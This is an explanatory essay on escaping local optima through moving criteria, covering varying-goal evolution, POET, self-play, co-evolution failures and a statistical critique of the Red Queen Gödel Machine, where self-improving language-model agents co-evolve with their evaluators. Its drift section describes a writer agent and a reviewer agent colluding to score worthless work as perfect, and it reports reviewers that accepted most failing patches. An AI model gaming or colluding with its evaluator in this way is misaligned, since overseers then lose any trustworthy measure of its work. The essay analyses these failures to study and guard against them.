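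Giving both agents the same 50 tasks removes some of the noise, but not enough. If one agent solves 45 tasks and the other solves all 50, they differ on five. When two equally good agents differ on five tasks, all five favour the same agent once in 16 times, so even a perfect score would fall just short of significance at the usual 95 percent level. More tasks make smaller gaps detectable. When the agents score near 90 percent, a five-point gap reaches two standard errors with about 290 tasks per agent, and a two-point gap with 1,800. But once both agents solve every task of a given difficulty, adding more tasks of that difficulty doesn't help tell them apart.

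### A ceiling is not a local optimum

Longer steps can free a search from a local optimum, but they won't help one at a ceiling, because better candidates may still be within reach.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one language-model agent wrote scientific papers and another reviewed them. In one run, the reviewer never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, so a better writer could not have scored higher. Its approval was weak evidence that the papers were good, because it matched human accept-or-reject decisions on only about 78 percent of real papers.

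Iacob slightly overstates the limit in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge) by saying that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". An agent can improve in ways the test doesn't measure, but the search then keeps the improvement only by luck.

### A peak on one test, a slope on another

Changing the test can also free a search from a local optimum. In the table, test A scores six positions using the heights given at the beginning, and test B scores the same positions differently.

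| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Test B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

A climber that starts at the first position and uses only test A moves to the second and stops. If it uses only test B, it never leaves the first position. But if it uses test A until it stops and then switches to test B, it climbs from the second position to the fifth, which is the best on both tests. This works because the second position is only a local peak on test A, and scores on test B rise from there to the fifth.

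The timing of the switches matters too. If the tests alternate after every step, the climber reaches the second position and then moves back and forth between the second and third forever. Two steps on each test are enough to avoid this. The tests also have to lead toward the same goal. If test B had its only peak at the first position, switching would send the climber back there each time.

### Goals that share parts

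Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, found that simulated evolution can reach a goal much sooner if the goal keeps changing. Some of their simulations evolved logic circuits, networks of simple components that compute a true-or-false answer from true-or-false inputs. A follow-up by Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, describes a typical pair of goals. One is

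(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other has OR in place of AND. The goal switched every 20 generations.

The switch can dislodge a poor solution. The four inputs have 16 combinations, of which the AND goal is true for four and the OR goal for 12. If the score is the number of combinations a circuit gets right, a circuit that always answers "false" scores 12 on the AND goal and might survive for a long time. After the switch to the OR goal, it scores only four. A circuit that solves the AND goal also drops, from 16 to eight, but if it computes the two XORs separately, it can recover by changing only the part that combines them.

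Kashtan, Noor and Alon measured how many generations a population took to find a perfect solution from a random start. For logic circuits, populations took far fewer generations when the goal switched between ones with shared parts than when it stayed constant.

Varying the goal sped up evolution more on harder problems, with the speed-up growing roughly as the 0.7th power of the number of generations needed under a constant goal. For example, a problem that needs ten times as many generations as another under a constant goal has a speed-up about five times as large, so it needs only about twice as many generations when the goal varies.

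Kashtan and colleagues got the largest speed-ups when each new goal shared subproblems with the one before. According to the 2009 paper, switching between random goals usually disrupts the search and rarely speeds it up.

The 2009 paper also solves a simpler model exactly. In its smallest version, an output depends on two adjustable numbers, a and b, with a small penalty for larger numbers. One goal requires a + b = 1. The search quickly reaches the line of points that meet this goal, then moves slowly along it towards the point with the lowest penalty, a = b = ½, because only the small penalty guides it. The other goal requires a − b = 1. If the goal switches when the search is at a = b = ½, the nearly flat surface becomes a steep slope that leads straight to a = 1 and b = 0, which meets both goals.

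That solution has twice the cost of the cheapest one for either goal alone, so varying the goals quickly produces a solution to both, but not the best solution to either. The model has no inferior local optima, so it explains how switching goals helps a search cross a plateau. The circuit that always answers "false" is closer to an example of a search trapped at a local optimum.

Varying the goals may also improve what a search can reach next. *Facilitated Variation*, a related study, found that populations evolved this way had neighbourhoods rich in useful forms, so a small mutation could produce a large, helpful change. This prepared them for new goals only if those goals resembled the old ones.

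It is hard to say in advance which goals are similar enough. *Introduction*, an Alignment Forum post that opens a series on modularity, criticizes the papers it found on this idea for never defining a "modular" change of goal. The 2009 paper does define one, but only for its linear model. Anyone choosing new tasks for a coding agent therefore has to rely almost entirely on judgement.

### Obstacle courses that multiply

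A search can also make its own tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. The courses contain gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A neural network controls each walker, which gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

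POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps.

1. It randomly alters courses whose walkers score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the walker that inherits it scores between 50 and 300, and it prefers courses unlike those it already has.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

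The system keeps up to 20 courses and drops the oldest to make room for new ones. Each course is a fixed test, so the criterion moves only because the set of courses changes and walkers can switch between them.

One walker escaped a local optimum this way. On flat ground it learned to move forward without standing up. At iteration 400, POET put a copy on a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and the copy eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this walker back to the flat course. With further training there it reached 349 points, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, the crouch stayed essentially unchanged after another 3,000 iterations on flat ground.

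Direct training on the harder courses failed. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had solved and ran the same training method from scratch five times on each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried a step-by-step sequence of courses leading to each target, with the same budget as POET. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the two harder groups.

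These comparisons favour POET because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses POET had already solved, much as Woolley and Stanley chose pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had already bred. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a particular target. In a fairer comparison, POET invented its own courses both with and without transfers. It solved courses of the hardest kind with transfers, but none in three runs without them. This is good evidence that the detours mattered.

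POET can still run out of new challenges because its courses vary in only five respects, each with a maximum. This limits how far the criterion can move. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a later version, also reports that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

### Opponents that improve

In *self-play*, a program practises against copies of itself, so its opponent gets harder to beat as the program improves. Wang and colleagues give board games as an example, and Go programs now reliably beat the best human professionals.

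A program wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, however good it becomes, so developers have to measure progress against earlier versions. If each version wins three games for every two it loses to the previous one, and these odds multiply from one version to the next, the tenth successor beats the original about 98 percent of the time.

The rules of Go determine the winner, so two copies of a program playing each other can't make a bad position count as a win. But the rules also limit what the program can learn. Wang and colleagues point out that no amount of competition at Go would teach a program to write poetry, and conclude that the tasks must change too.

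### Cycling, disengagement and drift

*Co-evolution* is a search in which two or more changing populations affect one another's scores, as opponents or as tasks and solvers do. It can fail by *cycling*. Suppose each new version of a rock, paper, scissors program trains only to beat the previous one. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper and the third plays scissors. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, but after three updates the program is back to playing rock.

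An archive reveals the cycle, because the version that plays scissors loses to the original version, which plays rock. The archive can also help end the cycle. If each new version is the best reply to all the earlier ones together, the three moves gradually become equally common in the archive, and a player that picks a move at random from it breaks even on average against any opponent. EURISKO's practice of keeping all three fleets in a cycle served a similar purpose.

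*Disengagement* happens when one side wins so regularly that the results no longer show differences between agents on the other side. Suppose agent B has twice agent A's odds of beating any opponent. The last column gives the number of games each agent must play before the expected gap between them reaches two standard errors.

| Opponent | A wins | B wins | Games per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched with A | 50% | 67% | 68 |
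| Odds of 100 to 1 against A | 1.0% | 2.0% | about 1,200 |
| Odds of 100 to 1 in A's favour | 99.0% | 99.5% | about 2,400 |

An opponent far too strong for both agents leaves them on a near-plateau, and one far too weak leaves them at a ceiling. POET accepts a new course only if it gives a score between 50 and 300, which guards against both problems.

*Drift* happens when an agent and its evaluator come to agree on something worthless. Suppose a writer earns a point when a reviewer accepts its paper, and the reviewer earns a point when the writer agrees with the verdict. If the writer calls every paper good and the reviewer accepts them all, both get perfect scores even if the papers are worthless. Neither can score higher by changing, so they keep doing this. As with a model that marks its own work, only outside judgements reveal the problem.

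### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator during the search and uses outside judgements to guard against drift. Its name refers to Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It searches much like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each version in its archive contains evaluators as well as agents that do the task, plus an editing agent that can rewrite them all. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into *epochs*.

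1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, which scores every task agent until the epoch ends.
2. During the epoch, the system creates and tests new agents and new evaluators. It tests the evaluators on *trusted labels*, examples that people or software tests have already judged.
3. At the end, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it agrees better with the trusted labels. If they tie, the old one stays.
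4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores from ordinary tests and the agents themselves.

The comparison allows for luck by using a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of each evaluator's likely accuracy. An evaluator right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73 and wins despite its lower raw accuracy.

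Old scores are deleted because evaluators have different standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 8 of one writer's 10 papers, and a strict successor accepts 5 of a second writer's 10 but would have accepted only 3 of the first writer's. Ranking the two by their recorded scores puts the worse writer ahead. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in an ablation, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the evaluator was replaced, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. With deletion, the correlation settled well below 1, so the new evaluator redirected the search.

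To reduce the computation that deletion requires, the system rescores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and checks for replacements at intervals that double. With a budget of 12,288 tests, this limits rescoring to about 25,000 records for each evaluator position, compared with about 75 million if the system rescored its whole archive after every test.

### Two tasks out of 28

The main coding experiment used DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The searches could use 85 of them, and Iacob and colleagues kept the other 28 for the final test. The baseline was a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a fixed evaluator. The Red Queen system used the same software tests but also had a code reviewer, which judged the coder's work and could be replaced. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with low reasoning effort for the agents that did the tasks and high effort for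 the agent that edited those agents. The table gives the percentage of the 28 test tasks that the final coders solved at each effort level.

| Coder | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Fixed evaluator | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in a standard program | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |

At low effort, the two searches differ by two tasks (23 against 21), or 7 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Iacob and colleagues ran each search only once, so they can't tell how much another run would have differed.

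How the searches progressed is more suggestive. They did about equally well for the same amount of computing until the baseline stopped improving. The baseline created its best coder after 429 million tokens and found nothing better in the next 2.1 billion. The Red Queen search found its best coder later, at 587 million tokens, but then found nothing better in about 2.3 billion more. If the moving criterion helped, it only delayed the stall.

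The baseline had probably not reached the test's ceiling, since its best coder still failed a quarter of the final tasks. The experiment doesn't establish whether the baseline was at a local optimum or had just become less likely to propose useful edits.

The gain may also have come from having a reviewer at all, rather than from replacing it. The review task gave the search extra labelled examples and a second skill to improve. Of the accepted code changes, 83 percent either affected code shared by the coder and the reviewer or changed both, so work on reviewing could have improved the coder directly. Separating these explanations would require a run that keeps the same reviewer throughout, and Iacob and colleagues don't report one for DeepSWE.

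Their analysis of the reviewers makes the replacements look less important. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 percent of the failing patches it saw, which Iacob and colleagues say gave the search "almost no signal". The last reviewer was stricter, accepting 21 percent of failing patches and 35 percent of working ones. But the winning coder existed before that reviewer took over, so the reviewer's better judgement can't explain the result.

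The closest available control comes from work on mathematical proofs, in which both the agent that wrote proofs and the agent that graded them could evolve. With evaluator replacement and an extra set of examples for the grader to reject, the best proof writer averaged 3.60 points out of 7 (95 percent interval 2.55 to 4.67). With a fixed evaluator and no extra set, the best proof writer averaged 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04). The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

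### Obstacles added on a schedule

Another experiment had more runs. It was based on the robot task from *Hyperagents*, in which agents write reward functions. During the search, the four-legged robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to jump as high as possible. One set of searches used the ordinary walking task throughout. In the other, an obstacle appeared in some trials after 20 evaluations, and a wider one appeared in further trials after 50. Iacob and colleagues set this schedule in advance, so the experiment tests a moving criterion but not a co-evolving evaluator.

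They ran five searches of each kind, and the best agent from each search wrote six reward functions for jumping.

| Search | Mean score | Standard deviation | Searches that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | 0.306 | 0.128 | 3 of 5 |
| Added obstacles | 0.365 | 0.053 | 5 of 5 |

The standard deviations cover 30 trials, but six trials of the same agent don't count as six independent searches. The gap between the means is about 2.3 standard errors if all the trials are independent, and about one if the six trials from each search are nearly identical. The number of successful searches is also inconclusive. If eight of the ten searches succeed and the schedule makes no difference, all five searches with obstacles will succeed 22 percent of the time.

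The searches with obstacles also had more varied tasks, which might have helped even without a schedule. A third set of searches with all the obstacles present from the start would show whether the change during the search mattered.

### The labels that stay fixed

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the criterion for its task agents but judges its evaluators by a fixed one. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system compares evaluators exactly on N equally weighted labels, every replacement raises agreement by at least 1/N, so there can be at most N replacements. An evaluator that matches every label is never replaced, even if a better one appears. Small test sets also make the scores noisy. If two reviewers score near 90 percent when tested independently on 100 labelled papers each, their scores must differ by about 8.5 points to be two standard errors apart.

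This arrangement is most useful where people have judged existing work but nobody has a test for new work. For example, many papers have known conference decisions, but there is no established way to grade a paper that an agent has just written. In the paper-writing experiment, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8 percent of papers from the baseline's writer. Without the reviewer that the Red Queen search produced, the figures are about 44 and 26 percent, so the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer. However, no human reviewer read the papers, and automated reviewers may share blind spots.

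Iacob and colleagues also tried to get the reviewers to do more than match the labels. After each replacement, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting generated papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The baseline's reviewer had accepted generated papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The reviewer produced under the new rule accepted both at similar rates, but it agreed with human decisions 80 percent of the time, down from 84 percent for a reviewer selected before the change.

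The rule counts it as a mistake whenever the old reviewer accepted a generated paper. This is reasonable while the writer produces poor papers, but as the writer improves, the rule will increasingly reward reviewers for rejecting good ones. People could correct this by judging a sample of the newest papers and adding their verdicts to the trusted labels, which would also give the reviewers harder cases to learn from.
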